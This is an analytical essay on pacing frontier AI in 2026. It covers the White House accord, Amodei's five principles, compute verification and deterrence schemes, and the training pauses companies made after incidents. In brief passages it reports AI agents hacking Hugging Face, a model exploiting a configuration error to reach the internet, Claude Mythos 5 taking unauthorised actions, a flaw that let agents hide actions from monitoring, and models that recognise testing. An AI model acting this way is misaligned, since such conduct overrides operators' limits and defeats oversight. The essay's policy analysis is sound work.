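Voluntary agreements avoid legislating altogether. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, only seventeen days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, it has four layers:

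- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in computer security, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

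Joel Thayer, the policy analyst who wants companies to give most of their compute to customers, argued in Townhall that the accord "beats years of rulemaking" by agencies that move far more slowly than AI. He has a point about speed. If the auditors are good, companies and their boards should also notice problems sooner.

But the accord was quick partly because it left the hardest questions open. It names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards at later meetings. It also sets no limit on capability, compute or pace that anyone could raise or lower. If an auditor reports that a model is dangerous, the company's own board, which also answers to investors, decides what to do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories thought lawmakers might have good reason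 to turn the four layers into law later.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei outlined such a law in his November essay, with five principles. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, both summarise them in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents to the public and gives sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
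2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block training, internal use or release, following a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
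4. **A speed limit.** A company has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a company needs to pass each one. It can block a model that is too capable for its safeguards even if the model poses no imminent danger.

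The first three principles mostly shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, and the last two give an agency power to act on what it learns. Congress would legislate once, and the agency could then change thresholds by administrative decision. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models, for this job. He prefers blocking models to capping compute, which makes sense because better methods quickly make a cap less effective.

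This proposal is the closest thing in the American debate to a central bank for AI, and it fits the incremental strategy better than the others here. An agency could raise one threshold a little, check the embedded evaluators' reports, and raise it again. Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A state legislature or a court could then act if the federal agency was too slow.

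The doubts are mostly about whether the agency would find out what it needs to know. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the principles but expects that a company could fill in a risk report without revealing much. He adds that the AI companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Bank supervisors face the same conflict between access and secrecy, but they have legal powers and a long tradition of confidentiality, both of which AI evaluators will need.

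CAISI would also have to grow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. Anthropic raised nearly a thousand times that amount when it went public, so it could outbid the agency for almost any hire.

### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

People who disagree about whether AI needs to slow down can still agree that someone should be able to slow it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the US government. They asked it to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but not yet to slow anything down. Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever signed. Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence Inc., warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

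Signing was easy for these people, since the statement doesn't oblige their employers to do anything. But the request is reasonable even to someone who doubts the danger, because tools for measuring and limiting AI research take years to build. If nobody has built them by the time the danger becomes obvious, governments will have to use whatever they have.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress argues that a frightened public would demand action and politicians might pass something badly thought out. Its example is a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive everyone else of compute. The Institute would rather specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, then encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety research and useful products.

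Vitalik Buterin proposed a much stronger tool in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if they receive new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so nobody could keep one company's chips running while switching off its rivals'. Buterin would try legal liability first and use this only if liability proved too weak.

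If compute grows two and a half times a year, a 90% cut returns the world to its compute level of two and a half years earlier, and a 99% cut to that of five years earlier. Capability wouldn't fall nearly as far, because developers would keep their newer methods and existing models. With weekly signatures, enforcement would take days, which is faster than any inspector could manage. But manufacturers would have to build the component into chips years before anyone needed it. Because the signatures work for every chip or none, they could act as an emergency brake but would be useless for small adjustments. Any of the three bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions on something else.

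Commitments triggered by test results also save time, because a company or government decides beforehand what it will do if a model passes a certain test and doesn't have to debate its response when that happens. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testers could not rule out that ability, so it turned the protections on as a precaution.

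This worked quickly, but Anthropic had written the trigger, run the tests and judged the results. A company that does all three can also rewrite the trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Triggers would be stronger in a law or an agreement between companies. People might also accept them more easily than an immediate limit, since someone who thinks AI will never automate most AI research gives up little by agreeing to slow down if it does.

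Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI develop the most general version of the idea, which they call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now but spend almost without limit preparing for it. Governments would collect reports from frontier companies, protect employees who warn officials about dangers, hire experts, test models, and set up secure ways for agencies to share what they learn. The burden on companies would be small. For example, an American reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months.

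These measures hardly slow anyone down, so a country can adopt them while racing. They shorten the response lag without changing the doubling time. But a government that is able to act may still not do so. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once established, and a government that has chosen not to restrict AI for five years may find it just as hard to start. If dangerous faults stay hidden, the need for regulation might also become clear too late for even a well-prepared agency.

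The tools might come sooner if one country built them at home before seeking a treaty. Plan A, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, starts with an international deal, but the team's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in practice it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later.

### Capture, loosening and bad measurements

An authority that can halt a company's training of a model within days has great power over a very valuable industry. Companies and politicians will try to influence it. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. A Hot Air column goes further and claims that Anthropic's associates and people the company has funded would end up doing the auditing. The column offers much more insinuation than evidence,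 but few people outside the AI companies know enough to examine a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for one of these companies or hope to.

The details of a bill can matter as much as who enforces it. A critic quoted in the same column complains that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, when today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. Laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. A low threshold could burden much smaller companies with rules meant for the largest. The choice may be innocent, since the European Union chose the same number several years ago. Either way, the problem would be easier to fix if an agency could update the definition.

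In a reply reported by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors. The debate over AI rules is public, and most people are wary of the industry. That is reassuring about the law Congress might pass in 2027, but less so about what the agency will be doing in 2035, when companies are still lobbying it and the public has lost interest.

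A president could also abuse the power directly, for instance by blocking a model from a company that had criticised him. Winter and Bullock would narrow what agencies may decide and make them answer to Congress and the White House. White House oversight would not protect against abuse by a president, so the agency would need a published standard for blocking a model, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The block could stay in force during the appeal, since otherwise a company could sue and carry on training, and the benefit of the agency acting quickly would be lost.

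The second danger is that an authority can loosen a limit as quickly as it can tighten one. In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. The reporting rule that Winter and Bullock praise never took effect because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Both restrictions depended on the executive, which could drop them without anyone else's approval.

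Legislators could make limits slower to loosen than to tighten. For example, an agency could lower a threshold on its own but would need new safety evidence and an outside review to raise it. This would suit a technology whose worst failures can't be undone, although it would increase the risk that a temporary limit becomes permanent.

A sunset clause, which ends a rule or a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, can reduce that risk, but much depends on what expires. If emergency limits lapse after six months, the agency has to keep justifying them, and a limit nobody can defend disappears. But if the agency's whole power lapses, a single deadlocked vote in Congress could remove every limit at once, just when companies have accumulated the chips to take advantage. Legislators could let individual emergency measures expire quickly and review the power itself every few years, with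 existing limits staying in place until they vote.

The third danger is that an authority acts fast on a bad measurement. Suppose a test for dangerous abilities gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, and officials run it on twenty harmless models a year. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If officials act only when two independent tests agree, that chance falls to about 5%. But if each test catches 80% of dangerous models, the two together catch only 64%. Every choice of trigger involves this trade-off, and only better tests can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

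Responding to an alarm in stages can limit the harm from mistakes. A first positive result might stop a company from using the model for two weeks while outsiders repeat the test, with a longer block only if they confirm the result. A false alarm would then cause a two-week delay, which most companies could bear, and the response to a real danger would still be immediate. This would work badly for a model that can recognise when people are testing it, since the second test would be as misleading as the first.

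Publishing the triggers helps with all three dangers, because companies know what to expect and outsiders can see when officials ignore their own rules. But it also shows companies how to avoid the triggers. Nvidia designed its chip for the Chinese market to fall just below a published threshold, and an AI company could do the same with a model. Regulators could publish the ability they are worried about and the consequence of finding it, but keep the test questions secret and change them often. They would still have to explain afterwards why a model had failed, in enough detail for a court to check.

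## How rivals could hold each other to a shared pace

A government that slows its own developers will want to know that its rivals are slowing down too, but an American agency can't send evaluators into Chinese companies as it can into American ones. In RAND's example with a harm of 1, a country gains 1.4 by racing against a restrained rival. Verification can therefore make restraint a country's best choice when its rival is restrained, if a country that cheats can expect to be caught and to lose more than 1.4.

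Inspections also have to come soon enough for the other rivals to respond. Suppose rivals inspect each other once a year, and one of them starts racing just after an inspection. If its capability doubles every four months, its best model will be eight times as capable by the next visit. With monthly visits, it would be only 1.2 times as capable. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even monthly visits worry him, because a company would know how long it had until the auditors came back. He would have research data centres continuously publish logs of their activity, so that rival companies and foreign governments could look for trouble themselves. They would have more reason to find it than a few auditors, and might be harder to fool.

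### Finding the chips

Training frontier AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas or researchers. Only a few companies design these chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that under Plan A, the United States and China would order these firms to supply only licensed customers. Both countries would send auditors to check where new chips went.

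Alexander calls this part easy, since the chip factories are all in the two countries or in client states "kept on very short leashes". Friedman thinks both Alexander and the plan give too little weight to other countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests, and could demand security guarantees or access to technology in return for their help. Having so few suppliers makes chips easy to control, but it also lets each supplier's government stall the agreement.

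Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's team expects investigators could find about 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace most of the others through sales records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Nobody has tried such a count, so 98.5% is only an estimate. Alexander applies it to China's chips, whereas Kokotajlo's team gives its estimate as a share of the world's AI compute. The team estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world total (an 80% confidence interval, so the true figure could be higher) without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. If China had a tenth of the world's AI compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's. The figures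 may also change, because the team was still updating its supporting documents in late September 2026, according to a column by the Japanese company Timewell.

Smuggling makes chips harder to count, even for an honest government. If smugglers have brought American chips into China, Chinese officials may not know where those chips are. The officials then couldn't prove that they had declared everything, and the United States would suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

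Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records with mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might use 40% of that in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s could take 18 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty starts to require approval. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training. The limit therefore makes it hard to break the ban in secret with today's methods, but it would also require many universities and small companies to move their chips into monitored buildings.

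### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing, preferably without reading every customer's conversation or stealing the company's secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines such devices with other checks. A simplified version would work like this:

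1. The devices compute a hash of everything that passes through the cables. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data.
4. A computer with no connection to the outside world repeats the calculations to see whether it gets the same results.

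The inspectors would need to repeat only a small fraction of the calculations. If they checked one in a thousand, a company that ran a thousand forbidden calculations would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one that ran five thousand would have a chance of over 99%.

But getting the same result proves only that the company ran the program it said it ran. The inspectors also have to decide whether that program was training a model. They could keep a list of approved models and code, or check how much data the program used, since training needs far more than answering a question does. Anyone with a copy of the model can reproduce even a very long answer from about two megabytes of input. A training run on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much.

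Engineers could also make training physically difficult. During training, the racks of chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers. Suppose inspectors removed the fast network that carries these updates and limited each rack to sending ten megabytes a second over a slower one. A rack would then need more than a day to send a full update for a model with a trillion internal numbers, even at one byte per number.

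A developer trying to cheat would look for ways to send less data. Covenant-72B's developers compressed their model's updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 training steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model, the limit would make training only about ten times slower. But Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and its developers trained only 20 copies in parallel, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, so nobody knows how well the method would work at that scale.

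80,000 Hours puts the initial cost of monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment could be ready in one to two years, but some parts are at an early stage. For example, inspectors might want to wipe a rack's memory regularly so that it couldn't store the results of secret training. When the engineering firm Amodo Design first tested this, the wipe took about a day and missed more than 100 terabytes.

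*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from whistleblowers. The equipment still has to be developed, so a government that wants to use it in 2029 has to pay for that work well before then. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

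Inspection could also leak secrets. If engineers limited leaks from the inspectors' computer to a thousand bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion internal numbers would take 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds. Plan A mostly avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their methods, but a less open agreement would not. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents, may eventually help. In one small test, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation itself, so inspectors could ask for proofs of only a tiny sample of calculations.

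### How much a hidden project could achieve

Kokotajlo's team imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, with smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. In this scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s in 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the public projects together have 200 times as much research compute as the secret one.

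The more strongly research depends on compute, the more this slows the secret project. The table shows how long a secret project would need to make the progress that everyone else could make in one year at full speed. In the last column, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. These figures are illustrations, not the team's own calculations.

| Hidden project's compute, compared with everyone else's | If research speed is proportional to compute | If research speed follows the square root of compute |
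|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 32 years |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 8 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 4.5 years |

Plan A's deal begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so it is plausible that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to get there, as estimated. But that estimate would be much too optimistic if inspectors missed 5% of the compute and the speed of research scaled with the square root of compute.

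Kokotajlo has a good answer to people who think a small secret project could build AGI in two years. If it could, unrestrained public projects, which have far more compute, could probably do it within a few months. So the more dangerous a hidden project is, the more dangerous the present race must be. This is a reason to want even an imperfect agreement, but a hidden project would be just as dangerous once the agreement existed.

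Kokotajlo's team gives the secret project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could sign the deal and cheat just to slow America down, without expecting to win. This is possible, but if anyone discovered the project, China would lose the deal and be back in a race with America that it was already losing.

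### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues want to ban research that leads toward superintelligence, but inspectors can't count ideas, and a researcher can think of a better training method without using a data centre. *Article IX*, a treaty text from If Anyone Builds It for checking such a ban, would have officials monitor where researchers live and work if they have studied forbidden topics or work in neighbouring fields. It would also put auditors inside some organisations, including former AI research organisations and those running projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

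These measures could reveal a large secret laboratory, especially if many well-known researchers suddenly changed jobs or disappeared from public life, but they would be much less likely to reveal five people with a new idea. They would also restrict the privacy of many people who had done nothing wrong. Governments could make the measures less harsh by paying researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners funded civilian research for former weapons scientists, partly so that other countries wouldn't hire them.

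Under Plan A, companies publish their research, so outsiders can check whether a new method is dangerous, but a secret project can read it too. Some critics would rather let only cleared American and Chinese researchers see advanced work. That might slow the spread of dangerous methods, but if those researchers found a very efficient method, both governments would have it and either could use it in secret. Plan A therefore tries to slow improvements in methods and get more of its progress from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

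This strategy works only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after eight years 16 of the same chips could train it in the same time. If they become sixteen times as efficient each year, that point would come in a little over three years. A cheat would then need only a small room, so nobody could be confident that a rival was holding back, and restraint would again depend on trust.

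By a rough estimate, a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip. On that estimate, the project under the power station would already have the raw computing power of half a million brains. It is slow only because nobody knows a method as efficient as the brain's, and inspectors cannot rule out that someone will find one. Scher and colleagues believe their measures would be technically sufficient today but accept that better methods could undermine them.

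### Destroying data centres if the agreement fails

Plan A proposes dealing with the overhang by destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal fails. Without this, Kokotajlo suggests, a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction.

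One way for rivals to hold each other to a shared pace is to design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other country. This would harm nobody physically, but either side might find a way to bypass the code. The other way is to build the data centres abroad. American ones might go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal failed, each country could seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's own territory. Kokotajlo expects the owners would destroy their chips first to stop the rival from taking them.

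He doesn't insist on these two countries, and thinks others would volunteer in return for money and influence over AI. Friedman complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations and ignores their interests. Canadians might well object to hosting a target. A host government could also threaten to seize the data centres for its own reasons, so the two powers would have to trust it as well as each other.

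It is also doubtful that anyone would carry out the threat, because the other side would retaliate. Suppose losing its new data centres in retaliation would do a country 10 units of harm, and a rival's superintelligence would do it 100. It should destroy the rival's data centres only if it thinks the rival has more than a 10% chance of otherwise succeeding. If its economy later depends so much on AI that the loss would do 40 units of harm, it should wait until that chance is above 40%. The threat therefore becomes less believable as countries build more data centres, just when a breakdown would be most dangerous.

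Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge, and wants it to be, so that nobody destroys data centres over a lesser dispute such as a tariff. He says the threat might still fail. After several years, American companies could claim to have a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments, worried but not enough to wreck their economies, could do nothing and hope that the Americans are right. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than the present race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the danger.

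Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, would stop countries from building the extra data centres and let methods improve instead. If the agreement failed, countries would need years to build more chips, so there would be much less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. But nobody can uninvent a method, and extra chips make it possible to use safer techniques that need ten times as much compute. Davidson's version seems better if governments would be afraid to carry out the threat, and Plan A seems better if the main danger is a secret project copying everyone else's methods.

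### Do threats make an agreement more stable?

Countries can threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that governments, once they understand what AI means for their security, will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to threaten it. Sabotage could range from a cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. If every government expects this, none gains by rushing toward a decisive advantage, and the threat might keep the peace much as nuclear deterrence has.

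This doesn't require trust, and it uses abilities that large countries already have to some extent. It could also help an agreement survive, because a country that considered leaving would know that its project might not last long enough to succeed.

But a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. In the comments under *Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, the essay's author points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while AI experts often disagree about what a new result means. If a government attacks whenever it sees a 15% chance of disaster, most of its attacks will be on projects that would not have caused one, even if its estimates are perfectly accurate. Its rival will see each of these attacks as unprovoked and may respond accordingly.

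The same critic adds that a country could use the threat for purposes other than enforcing the deal. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres even if everyone had kept the deal. An unstable president might do it for no good reason. Either government might refuse to sign for fear of this, whatever it thought about AI.

Threats therefore seem most likely to steady an agreement when violations are easy to recognise and both sides would lose about equally. They are most likely to provoke a conflict when projects are secret and each government has to guess what the other is doing. Monitoring makes threats safer because a country that can show it is complying is less likely to be attacked by mistake. Sabotage without monitoring gives countries a reason to hide their data centres underground, which makes compliance even harder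 to judge.

The essay criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes before they reach that point. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even unstructured bargaining with good information is better than the present situation.

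That is probably true, but a government deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival will want more certainty. The treaty could at least require both sides to suspend disputed research for 90 days while a joint group repeated the tests. This would give both governments time to find out whether they really disagreed about the risk, though it wouldn't resolve the disagreement if they did.

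### Problems that monitoring can't solve

Perfect monitoring could confirm that a company had followed the rules, but not that the rules were safe. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Even with complete records of how a company trained its model, they would have to judge whether the model was honest. A company that wants approval will interpret ambiguous results in its own favour, and a government that wants growth may do the same. If a model can conceal its faults, even a rival's experts may miss them.

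Monitoring that catches only training does little to stop existing models from doing research, and neither does equipment that restricts a data centre to inference. To detect such research, inspectors would have to know what people were using the models for, which creates a serious privacy problem. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could read almost anything people did with AI. By its account, the plan's guarantee that companies keep no record of customers' conversations would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of chips worldwide. That is 0.05% of the scenario's total in 2029. Larger amounts of compute would have weaker privacy protection or none, and the plan would ban the publication of more advanced models that people could run themselves.

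A Plan A author replied to the essay that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use and without that ban. Governments that wanted to reassure their citizens should probably choose this version. But research is easier to hide on chips whose work nobody is allowed to examine, so inspectors would have to rely more on limits such as slow connections between racks, which don't require anyone to read users' conversations.

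## Whether competitors have slowed down in practice

No AI developers have yet agreed on a shared pace for inspectors to check. But in 2026 several companies stopped or delayed part of their work without an agreement, and their leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. Such calls and short pauses have become common, but so far there is hardly any sign of a lasting slowdown in AI progress, which would be much stronger evidence that competitors can hold back.

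### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a pause if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

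In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but still thinks the letter made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a pause for alignment research, but the letter also asked for capable regulators and independent auditors. People are still trying to set up those institutions, and they could have started then without a stronger model to study.

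Anthropic had made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold and it could not be sure they were safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Next Web, Amodei had published a 19,000-word essay on AI's dangers to civilisation about a month earlier.

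The old pledge committed Anthropic to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, while the executive's argument makes restraint depend on them, as in a stag hunt. The change has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. Voluntary policies were also partly meant to give regulators something to copy, and a flexible policy can still do that. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that harm became more likely. Anyone relying on a similar promise today can expect the company to reconsider it under the same pressure.

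### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release between February and June that year. Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches. The four-month delay was longer than any of the training pauses described below, but a developer can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers.

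Soon afterwards the White House took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline by imposing export controls on a Friday evening in June. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *AI #173* that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask it to fix insecure code. He objects that two older models easily found the same weaknesses. Fable and Mythos were still offline almost a week later. The American government can therefore stop people using a frontier model within hours, though in this case it may have had a poor reason.

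OpenAI's pauses began after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first stopped using its frontier models for any research job that could run code or reach the internet, then let some of that work resume under tighter controls. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause applied only to its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused the training both because of the hack and because of early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy.

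OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed some smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The cause was two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also temporarily halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities.

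OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so either OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping or that date is wrong.

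During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The reviewers had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but three weeks after training restarted, they had not verified this.

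OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a rival that wanted to hold back only as long as OpenAI did might have waited three weeks too long.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. By late November it had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Customers therefore waited perhaps two months for a newer model. The wait was worthwhile if the successor is safer, but shelving the earlier model delayed a product by weeks and did not stop OpenAI from developing the next one.

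### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run differs from the other training pauses because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei argues in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the six-week delay is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of Anthropic's lead over China if Chinese developers kept up their usual pace.

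According to UA.News, Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than a hundred others. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei accepts that this will make up for part of the delay. Moving the engineers may matter more than the six weeks, because it could keep slowing capability research after January if they stay in their new roles.

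Tech Trenches doubts that the delay matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off the run by more than a month, and it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Tech Trenches still believes that the run was really delayed, because a company takes a legal risk if it lies in a prospectus.

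This is a good argument for outside confirmation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and they could presumably check when a training run starts. If the evaluators published the date, rivals would have one less reason to suspect a trick.

### Did anyone follow, and did progress slow?

The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together, but each company was dealing with its own incidents. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI published a proposal for limits the same day but did not announce a delay of its own. Companies have been much more willing to copy one another's words, and sometimes safety practices, than to pause when a competitor does.

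The next table gives an upper limit on the effect of each pause. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and that the company made no progress during the pause. The real reductions would be smaller because research continued.

| Pause | Length | Reduction in task length at the end | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 8% | Some research and, soon afterwards, smaller training runs |
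| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 6% | Tests of its own defences, and existing products |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least 42 days | 21% | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

By comparison, a year in which every developer stood still would make the length 88% shorter than it would otherwise have been.

No available measurement could detect effects as small as those in the table. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up is too uncertain to reveal a delay of a few weeks. The measurements do rule out a return to the earlier pace. Both METR's estimate and OpenAI's steep fall in perplexity cover months in which the companies had paused some of their training, and both still show much faster progress than in previous years.

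### Pressure to keep going

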